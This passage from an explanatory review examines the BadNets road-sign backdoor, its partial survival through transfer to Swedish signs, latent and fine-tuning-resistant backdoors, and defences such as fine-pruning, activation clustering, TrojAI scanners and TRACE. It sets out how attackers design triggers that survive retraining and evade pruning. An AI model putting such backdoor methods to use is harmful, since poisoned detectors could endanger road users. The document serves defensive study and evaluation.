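| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 48% |

Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker at every step, to half its original level at k = 100. This is better evidence that the neurons help cause the errors than the activity plots are, because the researchers changed the neurons and the errors increased.

The attacker gets most of the benefit at low amplification. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on clean signs and by 11.9 points on signs with the sticker. Beyond k = 50, further amplification lowers both accuracies by about the same amount. Even at k = 100, the network labels almost a third of the stickered signs correctly.

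The loss of accuracy on clean signs is also evidence against the claim that these neurons fire if and only if the sticker is present. A neuron in this layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input, w its weights and b a constant called the bias. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues state that they multiplied the biases as well as the weights. In that case the output becomes max(0, kw·x + kb), which is k times the old output. A neuron that output zero on clean signs would still output zero, and clean accuracy would change only through the randomness of retraining. Instead it fell steadily from 74.9% to 59.4%, so at least some of the neurons must also respond to ordinary Swedish road scenes. One possible reason is that Sweden prints its warning signs and many of its prohibitory signs on a yellow background.

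The 2017 text mentions only the weights. If the researchers left the biases unchanged, amplification could activate a neuron that had previously output zero. For instance, a neuron with w·x = 1 and b = −2 outputs 0, but multiplying its weights by k = 10 without changing the bias raises its output to 8. The loss of accuracy on clean images would then be partly a side effect of the method. The later, more specific description is probably correct.

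The strengthened attack is hard to judge because two results are missing. Gu and colleagues did not amplify comparable neurons in the detector without the backdoor, and greatly amplifying a few features might make any network more likely to misread a sign with any sticker on it. They also do not report how accurate the strengthened detectors were on US signs, which the developer can check before she retrains. The amplified neurons feed into the US detector's original fully connected layers, which were trained on much smaller values, so accuracy on US signs may have dropped enough for her to reject the detector. An attacker could retrain those layers to restore accuracy, but Gu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

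### Where the 25% comes from

The most quoted figure from the Swedish experiment is a 25% drop in accuracy. The abstract doesn't mention the amplification behind this figure, so it seems to apply to the backdoored detector as first trained, but the Swedish version of that detector lost 13.3 points.

The 25% figure is for the strengthened attack. In the body of the paper, Gu and colleagues highlight k = 20, which they say reduces accuracy by about 25% on signs with the sticker and 3% on clean ones. They do not say which figures they subtracted. On signs with the sticker, the k = 20 network scored 45.1% and the unstrengthened control scored 70.2%, a difference of 25.1 points. The k = 20 network scored 68.3% on clean signs, so the sticker lowered its own accuracy by 23.2 points.

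The 3% drop in clean accuracy reported for k = 20 doesn't match any obvious baseline. Clean accuracy at k = 20 is 4.4 points below the control's 72.7% and 6.6 below the unaltered backdoored network's 74.9%. It is 3.0 points below the figure for k = 10, but that would be an odd baseline. The pair of reported numbers fits the k = 10 row somewhat better. That version scored 3.6 points lower without the sticker, and 25.2 points lower with it, than the unaltered network did on clean signs. The researchers may have read the wrong row, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

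The journal version makes the misreading more likely. In its list of contributions, Gu and colleagues first attribute the 25% loss to plain retraining, then introduce strengthening as a new method that increases the effect further. But in their own table, a loss that large appears only after strengthening.

### The layers that stayed frozen

Every Swedish result depends on the developer leaving the convolutional layers unchanged, because those layers contain the neurons that respond to the sticker. Gu and colleagues did not test what happens if the developer continues training the whole network on Swedish images, which is an obvious way to improve a detector that gets a quarter of clean signs wrong.

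A later experiment with German and Belgian signs suggests that the backdoor would then have faded. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) mainly concerns a different kind of backdoor, which the attacker builds into the network's structure instead of its weights. For comparison, the paper also put a BadNets-style backdoor into a classifier of German signs and fine-tuned the classifier on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The network slowly unlearned that backdoor during fine-tuning. A backdoor that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the Belgian images, while the structural one remained.

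## Why would a backdoor outlast retraining?

The most likely explanation is that retraining left the neurons that respond to the sticker unchanged, and the new layers learned almost nothing about them. Gu and colleagues showed that the US detector has such neurons and that they still respond to the sticker on Swedish signs. The rest is an inference from their results and from how networks learn, and they did not test it directly.

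### What the new layers learn about the sticker

The developer freezes the convolutional layers, so the neurons that detect the sticker keep doing so. Their outputs go into the first of the new fully connected layers, whose weights start at small random values. At each training step, every weight changes in proportion to its gradient, which for one image is

gradient = δ × a

Here a is the output of the neuron at the start of the connection, and δ is how much the network's error would change if the input to the receiving unit changed slightly. If a neuron outputs zero on an image, that image doesn't change the neuron's outgoing weights. The Swedish training photographs contain no stickers, so the sticker neurons output almost zero on all of them, and their outgoing weights stay close to their random starting values.

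These leftover random weights have little effect on clean signs because they multiply numbers near zero. A sticker makes the neurons fire strongly, so the weights pass a large signal into layers that were never trained to handle it. If that signal outweighs the signal from the sign's own features, the network's classification changes.

Take a new layer that has to tell prohibitory signs from mandatory ones, using two frozen neurons. Neuron A responds to a red ring. It outputs 1 for prohibitory signs and 0 for mandatory signs, which are blue. Neuron S responds to the sticker and outputs only 0.01 on any clean sign. The layer computes

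score = w_A × A + w_S × S + b

and answers "prohibitory" if the score is positive and "mandatory" if it is negative. Before training, w_A and b are 0, and w_S happens to be −0.5.

The first training image, a prohibitory sign, has a score of almost zero, so the network gives "prohibitory" a probability of about 50% instead of 100%. With a learning rate of 1, w_A rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and w_S rises by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If training ends with w_A = 4 and b = −2, w_S has moved only a hundredth as far as b, from −0.50 to −0.52, because S is 0.01 on every clean image. The table shows what happens when someone adds a sticker.

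| | Score of a prohibitory sign | Score of a mandatory sign |
|---|---|---|
| No sticker | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Sticker, S outputs 3 | +0.4 | −3.6 |
| Sticker, attacker has doubled S's output to 6 | −1.2 | −5.2 |

When S outputs 3, the prohibitory sign keeps its label but loses most of its margin. A dirtier or more distant prohibitory sign that scored only +1 without the sticker would already be misclassified. Doubling S's output causes the detector to misclassify the typical prohibitory sign too. The mandatory sign is still classified correctly in both cases, because the random weight happens to shift the score toward its class. If w_S had started at +0.5, the sticker would have reduced the margin of mandatory signs instead.

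### What this predicts

In this account, the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the detector gives. The direction in which the trigger pushes the output depends on the random starting weights of layers that the developer creates later, and a second retraining would probably change it. The attack should therefore cause errors in general rather than, for example, turn one class into "speed limit".

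The Swedish results fit this explanation, but they don't show whether the sticker always pushes the network towards the same answer. In the example, the sticker makes mandatory signs less likely to be misclassified. In the real network, accuracy fell in all five classes, so the sticker cannot have favoured the same sign class every time. Its effect could plausibly vary with the position and appearance of the sign, because the network has many sticker neurons and several new layers. But the detector can also answer "no sign", and a constant push towards that answer would also lower accuracy in all five classes. A count of each type of wrong answer would show which explanation is right, but Gu and colleagues do not give one.

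This explanation also predicts that amplification makes the attack stronger. The new weights start at about the same size whatever the attacker has done, so multiplying a neuron's output by k multiplies the push by about k. The benefit should level off, because strengthening a push that already outweighs the evidence from the sign can't make the label any more wrong, and signs that belong to the class the push favours will still be labelled correctly. In the Swedish tests, the benefit did level off, above k = 50.

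The loss of clean accuracy at high k suggests that the sticker neurons are somewhat active on ordinary Swedish scenes. The new layers therefore get some training signal about them, and this signal grows with k. If a neuron's output is ten times larger, the gradients of its outgoing weights are also about ten times larger. The resulting weight change is multiplied by the larger output, so it moves the score about a hundred times as far. If an attacker amplifies the neurons too much, they disturb the scores for clean signs, and the developer's training then tends to correct for them. This may be part of why the benefit levels off.

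A network trained on clean data also has neurons that Swedish road scenes rarely activate, so an unusual object on a sign could disrupt it in the same way. Poisoned training would make the response to one particular object much stronger. This would explain why the sticker also lowered the Swedish control network's accuracy, but by much less.

Retraining the same backdoored detector many times from different random weights would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the average loss should stay similar while the wrong answers change from run to run.

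### A published version of the argument

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, make a similar argument for a simple linear classifier. For an image x with label y, its gradient is

(σ(w·x) − y) × x

where w is the list of weights and σ turns the score into a probability. The gradient is always a multiple of the image itself. Training on new images can therefore move the weights only in directions that are combinations of those images. If there are fewer images than pixels, some directions remain in which the weights cannot move at all, and a trigger that is absent from the new images may lie in one of them.

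Their classifier starts the new task with its old weights, so it keeps its old reaction to the trigger. The Swedish network's fully connected layers started from random weights, so any reaction they had to the trigger was arbitrary. This is one reason to expect the trigger to have a weaker and less predictable effect on the Swedish network.

Salman and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. They put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, left the labels correct and trained a network on the result. They adapted the network to a range of other tasks, using training images without yellow squares. The researchers counted how often adding the square to a correctly classified image caused any misclassification, which is close to what the Swedish experiment measured.

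When only the last layer was retrained, the square caused more errors across the tasks tested than it did in networks adapted from clean ImageNet. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on sensitivity after transfer. That fits the explanation above. The strength of the link between the square and "dog" depends largely on the last layer, which the developer discards. For the square to cause errors after transfer, the earlier layers need only contain something that responds to it.

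Another result from Salman and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They added the square to training images for the new task at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. In the two-neuron example, this would let the layer learn to ignore S, with w_S falling towards zero. Yet some of the sensitivity remained when they froze the earlier layers, while retraining every layer on the same mixture of images removed it. Perhaps the square also disturbs neurons that the network needs for ordinary recognition, and a new last layer cannot recover information that the frozen layers have lost. The averages that Gu and colleagues plotted for the US detector do not rule this out.

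A reaction like this can survive transfer learning even when nobody has attacked the network. Salman and colleagues found that a yellow circle pushes ordinary ImageNet networks towards ImageNet's tennis-ball class. After they adapted such networks to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, the circle still skewed the predictions. It had no such effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The road-sign code that Gu and colleagues released also starts from an ImageNet network, so some of the Swedish control's reaction to a yellow square may have come from that network.

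### Does transfer learning destroy ordinary backdoors?

Two years after the Swedish experiment, Yao, Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that ordinary backdoors are poorly suited to how people build networks, because most users customise a model that someone else has trained. They went further in the preprint, *Regula Sub-rosa*, writing that transfer learning would leave an ordinary backdoor's rules "completely disrupted".

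The Chicago group reasons that an ordinary backdoor fails after retraining because it links a trigger to one of the network's existing classes, and the developer replaces the layer that contains those classes. They also reason that an attacker cannot train a link in advance to a class that exists only in the new task, because the network he is poisoning has no such class. The group did not test this reasoning by retraining an ordinary backdoored network, and their account of BadNets leaves out the Swedish result.

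The two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of the backdoor. The neurons that respond to the sticker are in the convolutional layers, and they survive if the developer freezes those layers. The rule "if there is a sticker, answer speed limit" also needs the fully connected layers and the old list of classes, and retraining destroys both. The Chicago group, who counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen answer, were right about the rule. Gu and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy, and the surviving neurons are enough to cause one. "Completely disrupted" is therefore too strong for a random-target attack, but it fairly describes what should happen to the stop-sign attack.

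### Letting the developer write the rule

In a latent backdoor, the attacker ties the trigger to the internal features of a class that he expects the developer to add, so that the network's frozen layers respond to the trigger much as they respond to that class. When the developer retrains the network to recognize the class, the network also learns to give that label to images containing the trigger.

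Suppose the attacker has a network for German signs and expects someone to adapt it to US signs. He collects some pictures of US stop signs and temporarily retrains the network to recognise them. He then chooses an internal layer and computes a patch that makes other signs look like stop signs at that layer. In symbols, he looks for the patch that minimises

D(F(x with patch), F(stop sign))

where F is the output of the chosen layer and D is the average squared difference. He next adjusts the network's weights to make the match closer, while also training it to classify clean images correctly. Finally he puts back the original German output layer, so the released network has no stop-sign class for anyone to inspect, and recommends that users freeze the layers up to the chosen one.

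The developer then trains new layers on US signs, including stop signs. Unlike the sticker neurons in the Swedish case, the features behind this trigger are active during retraining, because genuine stop signs activate them. The new layers learn to associate those features with the label "stop sign", so when the patch produces the same features on another sign, the network labels it a stop sign too. The attack should therefore work better when the developer's network is better at recognising stop signs.

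### From German signs to US signs

The Chicago group tested this on a traffic-sign network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on about 39,000 images of 43 types of German sign. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the two fully connected layers on 3,650 images of 17 US sign types from LISA, the dataset behind the stop-sign experiment. The freezing was much the same as in the Swedish test, but this network was a classifier that received already cropped signs.

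The attack used 50 images of one randomly chosen US sign type, none of which the developer trained on. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image. After retraining, the network assigned all 340 test images with the trigger to the chosen sign type. Its accuracy on clean US signs was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a network adapted from an untampered German-sign network, so the developer would see nothing wrong when testing accuracy on clean signs.

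With only one image of the chosen sign type, the attack succeeded 70.1% of the time on average over 20 runs. The weaker result makes sense, because it is hard to tell from one image which features all signs of that type share.

The attack depended heavily on the computed pattern. When the researchers replaced it with 100 randomly generated patterns, the success rate stayed below 20%. With this method, an attacker who wants a backdoor for a chosen class to survive retraining must use a pattern computed for the network and that class, rather than any sticker they like. A plain yellow square would probably work poorly, although the group did not report trying one.

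*Regula Sub-rosa* also describes what it calls a real-world attack on traffic signs. In the scenario, an attacker puts a sticker on a speed-limit sign so that a car mistakes it for a stop sign and brakes suddenly, the reverse of the error in the 2017 experiment. The researchers photographed real stop signs on a US street with smartphones and used the pictures to build the backdoor. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with all the photographs and 67.1% of the time with one. The paper gives the number of photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another.

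The trigger in this test was a digital square in the corner of the image, according to the setup described for all the experiments. The group does not report printing a sticker or photographing one on a sign. The attacker used the photographs only to teach the program what a stop sign looks like. The test shows that an attacker can build a latent backdoor without pictures from the developer's own dataset, but it provides no evidence that a camera would pick up the trigger from the street.

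### How many layers must the developer retrain?

The Chicago group placed a latent backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face-recognition network and varied which layers the developer retrained. The attack's success rate fell to 0% whenever retraining changed a layer before the 14th.

An attacker would therefore like to place the backdoor in as early a layer as possible, but for signs, the earliest that worked well was the sixth, which is the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers produce so many numbers that the matching procedure often failed, though an attacker with more resources and data might do better. The developer doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, so her safest choice is to retrain them all. But with a fixed amount of training data, the face network became less accurate on clean images as more of its layers were retrained.

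The 0% applies only to the chosen class, on faces, so the trigger may still have caused other mistakes. Salman and colleagues counted every kind of mistake and found that the yellow square still caused extra errors after they retrained all the layers, though fewer than when they froze most of them. The feature can therefore partly survive after the rule is gone, even when no layers are frozen.

In a typical network, a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image gets no gradient during retraining on clean images, so its incoming weights don't change. But it shares its inputs with active neurons, and those inputs change as the earlier layers adapt to the new signs. The neuron then applies the same weights to different inputs and may stop responding to the sticker. This is more likely the more the earlier layers change. This mechanism would explain why the ordinary backdoor in the 2022 experiment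 with German and Belgian signs faded slowly during full fine-tuning.

### Backdoors designed for full fine-tuning

Since 2025, researchers have tested backdoors in large pre-trained vision models, which many developers now use as a starting point. Some of these backdoors survive fine-tuning well, but the attackers had to design them to do so.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this question, since it lets the developer retrain every layer. Earlier attacks often fell to success rates of 1–3% under this retraining. On aerial photographs with a ResNet-50 network, the latent backdoor succeeded about 2% of the time, while the paper's new attack succeeded 87% of the time. The new attack's highest success rate in any test was 97%.

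In the new attack, the attacker first simulates the developer's fine-tuning. He collects images similar to those she will use, fine-tunes ten copies of the network, and computes a trigger that works on all of them. He then trains the network on the trigger and the developer's task together, so that both depend on the same features and her fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite them. Finally, he suppresses the trigger's visible effect before releasing the network, and the developer's fine-tuning restores it.

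Again unlike a Post-it note, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. It changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, so nobody could stick it on a sign. When Jin and colleagues used simple wave or noise patterns instead, the attack could be effective before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning largely erased it. This is more evidence that an arbitrary trigger works poorly once the whole network changes.

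The attacker also has to guess the new task fairly closely. When the attacker built the backdoor on one collection of aerial photographs and the developer used another, the trigger made ResNet-50 label 87% of images from other classes as "parking lot". The figure was 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2, two larger pre-trained models. But a backdoor built on photographs of house numbers worked only 0.04% of the time after fine-tuning on handwritten digits, compared with 45% when the developer also used house numbers, even though the ten classes were the same. US and Swedish road signs are more alike than house numbers and handwriting, but Jin and colleagues did not test road signs, so it is hard to say how well a backdoor would survive that change.

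Lighter fine-tuning tends to remove less of a backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), a backdoored version of CLIP kept an average success rate of 94.17% after three passes over 30,000 clean photographs. Three passes may not change the weights much. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models in which the attackers measure which parts of a model ordinary fine-tuning barely alters, then put the backdoor only there. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. A developer can therefore leave part of a network nearly frozen without intending to.

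In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to repair backdoored detectors of three modern designs with a small amount of clean data, only 100 images in the case of traffic signs. The best of the standard fine-tuning and pruning methods still left a median attack success rate of 65% on signs and 94.5% on a set of everyday objects. The list of classes stayed the same throughout, so nothing forced the detector to discard the old rule, and clean images created little training pressure to do so. The results show how durable a backdoor can be when a developer updates a detector for the same task, but leave open what would happen if she adapted it to another country's signs.

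### Do developers still freeze layers?

For detectors, freezing layers is now more an option than a standard step. Current software from Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO detectors, trains every layer by default. In its guide, the company recommends freezing the first ten of about two dozen modules when the new dataset is small and similar to the old one. A developer with a couple of thousand Swedish signs might follow that advice, but would still retrain more than half of the modules, including the later ones, which correspond most closely to where Gu and colleagues found the sticker neurons.

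Ultralytics also describes how to freeze all of the older YOLOv5 except its final output layers, which it suggests when the main change is the number of classes. This would leave even more of a backdoored detector intact than the Swedish developer did.

Freezing layers can lower a detector's accuracy, which gives developers a reason to freeze fewer of them. In *Sketch2Sim* (2026), which covers a system for reading hand-drawn circuit diagrams, a detector scored 0.758 on a strict measure of accuracy with no layers frozen, 0.726 with ten frozen and 0.624 with 22, but freezing 22 layers cut the training time by almost half. *Bee Detection and Tracking at Hive Entrance using YOLO11 and ByteTrack* (2026) reports a smaller difference on the same kind of measure, about 0.785 with full fine-tuning and 0.75 with the main feature layers frozen throughout. Other developers still freeze layers deliberately.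 The vehicle detector in *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) keeps its pre-trained feature layers fixed so that training on a new dataset doesn't erase what they have learned.

These individual projects don't show how many developers choose each method. According to Jin and colleagues, full fine-tuning remains common for moderately sized vision models, but methods that train only a small number of parameters are becoming more important. One of these, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. In a single LoRA test, the developer updated 2.54% of the parameters, and the trigger still worked 55% of the time.

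## Have others reproduced the attack, and can it be found or removed?

Researchers have rebuilt the US attack at least three times, twice in or around the laboratory that developed it and once elsewhere. No other team appears to have published a repeat of the US-to-Swedish transfer experiment. Several defences can detect or weaken this kind of backdoor, but a defender's options depend on whether she has the training images, the trained network or only the images it receives on the road.

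### Rebuilding the US attack

Gu and colleagues were the first to reproduce the attack, and their released code gave almost the same stop-sign results as their paper. They also put their trained networks online, both clean and backdoored. *SentiNet* (2018) describes a defence against attacks confined to a small part of an image and tests it on the backdoored sign detector from that release. Because this test reused the original detector, it doesn't show that a second team can create such a backdoor.

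Liu and colleagues rebuilt the random-target attack in 2018 and got a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of 99.2%, close to the 2017 detector's 86.4% and 98.5%. But two of the three researchers had also worked on the original, so they may have repeated undocumented choices from the first experiment.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a separate team, rebuilt the stop-sign attack for a classifier in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They cut the signs out of the LISA video frames, scaled them to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes: restriction, speed-limit, stop, warning and yield. They pasted a picture of a Post-it near the bottom of some stop signs, labelled these as speed limits and added them to the training set. They checked that the backdoor worked but don't give its success rate on signs, so it can't be compared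 with the 90.3% from 2017. Their network also had an easier task than a detector, because the signs had already been cropped from the frames.

This rebuild does help answer how many poisoned road signs an attacker needs, which the 2017 paper left open. Chen and colleagues' backdoor worked when they poisoned 15% or 33% of a class, but not at 10% or less. They are inconsistent about which class they mean. In one place the percentages refer to stop signs, and in another the 15% refers to images labelled as speed limits, which fits their method better. Either way, the stop-sign backdoor needed a larger share of poisoned images than the 10% that was enough for handwritten digits.

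Other teams have designed new backdoors for detectors. *BadDet* (2022), for example, describes four kinds and tests them on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The evidence that poisoned training data can put a backdoor in a detector therefore no longer comes only from the New York group.

### The Swedish result has no independent repeat

The evidence for the Swedish result is still the small set of networks that Gu and colleagues trained. The closest later experiments differ too much to count as replications. The German-to-Belgian and German-to-US tests used classifiers rather than detectors, and the German-to-US test also used a latent backdoor instead of an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US detector, but on additional US signs rather than signs from another country.

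Repeating the experiment should be fairly easy, since the Swedish photographs and the US networks are public. Someone could retrain the clean and backdoored detectors ten times each, starting from different random weights, to see whether the backdoor's extra loss of 10.8 points is typical.

Official documents have mostly treated the survival of backdoors through transfer learning as established. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for research proposals, states without qualification that Trojans can persist after transfer learning. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), credits BadNets with demonstrating this "in image classification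 models". The network was in fact a detector, and the report's summary of BadNets doesn't mention that only part of the effect survived. IARPA's *TrojAI* web page is more cautious and says that Trojans "could potentially persist".

### Removing the quiet neurons

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the attack to test defences against it. They assumed that the customer has the finished network and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger.

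Their first defence was pruning, which means removing neurons. The customer runs her clean images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She then removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen too far. This should work because a neuron that responds mainly to the sticker is mostly inactive on ordinary road scenes.

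In the group's tests on sign, face and speech networks, pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect. Removing the next ones, which served the backdoor, sharply reduced the attack success rate. Further pruning removed neurons that the network needed for its ordinary work. The sharp drop came only after the customer had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network. She has no triggered images to test on, so she can't see this drop and has to rely on clean accuracy instead. When she limited the loss of clean accuracy to about four percentage points, the sign backdoor still had a success rate of 35%.

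The other defence, fine-tuning on clean images, only reduced the attack's success rate on the sign detector to 92.1%, because clean images hardly activate the neurons that respond to the sticker.

In fine-pruning, the customer first prunes the network, which removes many of the sticker neurons, and then fine-tunes it, which repairs the damage to ordinary accuracy. The table shows the results for the sign detector in per cent. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the share of stickered signs that the detector still labelled correctly.

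| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 85.7 | 92.1 | 6.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 87.3 | 28.8 | 62.2 |

Fine-pruning lowered the attack's success rate to 29%, only a little below the 35% left by pruning alone. Its main benefit over pruning was clean accuracy, which ended up higher than before the defence. The remaining 29% overstates the backdoor's effect, because the sticker causes some errors even without a backdoor. The 2017 detector without the backdoor labelled 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, about 20 points more than the repaired one.

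An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that the network uses for ordinary signs. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of this attack from 90% to 37%.

The single-target backdoor, which makes a detector read stop signs as speed limits, might be easier to remove, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. They did test backdoors that produced a chosen answer in face and speech networks, where fine-pruning cut the success rate to 0% and 2%, respectively. The researchers point out that a random-target attack is easier to carry out and harder to defend against because any wrong answer counts as a success.

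If the developer in the Swedish scenario had pruned the last convolutional layer of the US detector before freezing it, she would probably have removed many of the neurons that carried the sticker's effect into her network. This is an inference from the US results, since Liu and colleagues did not adapt their pruned detector to another country's signs.

### Finding the poisoned images

Chen and colleagues looked for the poisoned images instead, using a method called activation clustering. A backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's own features, but it gives a stickered stop sign the same label because it has recognised a stop sign together with a sticker. The method relies on this difference, which shows up in the last hidden layer, just before the output.

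The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the activity of that layer. For each class separately, she compresses each image's record to ten numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the class into two groups of images with similar activity. In the poisoned speed-limit class, one group should contain the real speed-limit signs and the other the stop signs with stickers.

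Chen and colleagues report that their method separated the poisoned sign images from the clean ones with 100% accuracy, at both 15% and 33% poisoning. It did equally well in a harder test, in which they relabelled both stop signs and speed-limit signs as warning signs. The warning class already contained pictures as different as pedestrian crossings and merging lanes, so k-means might have separated those from each other instead of isolating the poisoned images.

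Poisoned images can be separated from clean ones by clustering the network's activity, but not reliably by clustering the raw pixels. When Chen and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activity sorted almost all of the images correctly, while clustering the pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly.

K-means always produces two groups, even when the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect group and see how it labelled that group's images. In the poisoned speed-limit class, it labelled 45% of them as stop signs and few or none as speed limits. When the class was clean, it gave 75% of the excluded images their original label. A person can also look at the images. The average of those in the poisoned group was recognisably a stop sign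 with a note on it.

The defender can then delete the poisoned images and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. Chen and colleagues tested relabelling only on digits. It removed the backdoor almost completely after 14 passes through the relabelled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full set.

Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to protect people who train their own networks on data collected by others. Neither victim in the 2017 paper could use it, because neither receives the poisoned training set.

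### TrojAI and the stop sign

TrojAI was meant for people who have only the finished network. The Army Research Office's call introduces the problem with the New York example and adds a self-driving car that runs the stop sign because of the sticky note. The call excludes methods that cluster the training data, because a user won't have that data.

The call also suggests that an attacker might need "just a few additional examples" of mislabelled stop signs. NIST, which ran the tests, repeats this claim without the "might" on its web page *TrojAI* (2019). The experiments on road signs don't support this claim. Liu and colleagues poisoned half of their enlarged training set, and Chen and colleagues couldn't make the backdoor work with 10% of a class poisoned.

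The programme started in 2020 and ran as a series of contests. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify those. The software was tested on networks the teams had never seen. In the early rounds, the networks classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the usual trigger was a small coloured polygon.

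Gu and colleagues had not measured how selective a trigger can be. In some of these networks, the testers trained backdoors that worked only on one class of sign, only in one part of the picture or only when the polygon had a particular colour. To limit a backdoor to one class, they also put the polygon on signs of other classes during training and kept the correct labels. An attacker could use the same technique to make a yellow sticker affect only stop signs.

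The teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, software trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored checks a new network's weights for statistical oddities. This is fast but works less well on larger networks. In trigger inversion, software adjusts a patch on images of, for example, stop signs until the network classifies them as speed-limit signs. If the network is backdoored, a small patch that works on nearly every image should be easy to find. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests.

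Such patches also exist for clean networks. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because networks learn shortcuts from unpoisoned data that look like backdoors. The detection software also tended to overfit to the round it was built for. It often worked on new network designs but was very sensitive to changes in training, such as a different learning rate.

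### Scanning a finished detector

Trigger inversion is much harder for a detector than for a classifier, because each image contains many boxes and the software has to consider many combinations of objects, positions and classes. In TrojAI's first round on detectors, scanners written for classifiers averaged 50 hours per network, but the limit was ten minutes.

A team led from Purdue University cut the time to a few minutes with a program called ODSCAN. It first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it optimises a patch against all the relevant boxes for a few steps, then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly. It also restricts the patch to a polygon, since most triggers for detectors are things someone could attach to an object.

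The team ran ODSCAN on 594 detectors, 290 of which had backdoors. Its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from classifiers. In the harder of the two contest rounds on detectors, it scored 0.926, meaning it had a 92.6% chance of rating a randomly chosen backdoored detector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

The scanner is accurate enough to be useful, but a user can't treat an alarm as proof. About half of the test detectors had backdoors, and the share in ordinary use is presumably far smaller. If one downloaded detector in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner is right 94% of the time on both backdoored and clean detectors, a scan of 1,000 detectors would probably flag the backdoored one along with about 60 clean ones.

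ODSCAN seems well suited to the single-target stop-sign backdoor, which has one small patch, one victim class and one target class. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that ODSCAN fails when an attack has no specific pair of classes, which is true of the random-target US detector and probably also of the Swedish network.

The same paper describes the limits of another scanner, MIA, which looks for disagreement between the part of a detector that proposes boxes and the part that classifies them. MIA works only on detectors with these two stages, such as Faster R-CNN, and assumes that the backdoor is in only one of them. In the 2017 detector, the sticker neurons are in convolutional layers that feed both stages, so it is unclear how well MIA would work on it. The paper's own method looks for a shift in the distribution of the predictions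 a detector makes before it discards overlapping boxes.

A backdoor weakened by retraining may be harder to find. Reese and colleagues tested this only on language models, with mixed results. In one contest round, most detection programs did almost as well on backdoors with low success rates as on strong ones. In another, four programs separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but the worst of them did no better than chance when the backdoors were weaker. Nobody in the programme ran a similar test on road signs, where the backdoor's 18% success rate in the Swedish network would make detection a demanding test.

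### Checking each picture

A user who can't inspect the network can still check the pictures it receives. Many of these checks work because a trigger tends to dominate the network's output. The user disturbs the picture, for example by adding noise or laying another image over it. Ordinary detections usually change, while those caused by a trigger often stay the same. But many defences built for classifiers get worse or fail when applied directly to detectors, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

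*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, a method built for detectors. TRACE blends unrelated backgrounds into an image and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. In an exploratory test, the researchers pasted a dog, a person and a trigger onto ten backgrounds. With all three detectors tested, only the trigger kept a high confidence score on every background.

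Stop signs are a problem for this test even without a backdoor. They look almost the same everywhere, so a detector's confidence in them is nearly as steady as its confidence in a trigger. The researchers call them "natural backdoor objects". TRACE therefore compares each object that gets steady confidence with a standard picture of its class and clears those that match. A stickered stop sign that the detector labels a speed-limit sign shouldn't match the standard picture, so this step shouldn't clear it. TRACE does much worse when the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, because there is no foreign patch to detect.

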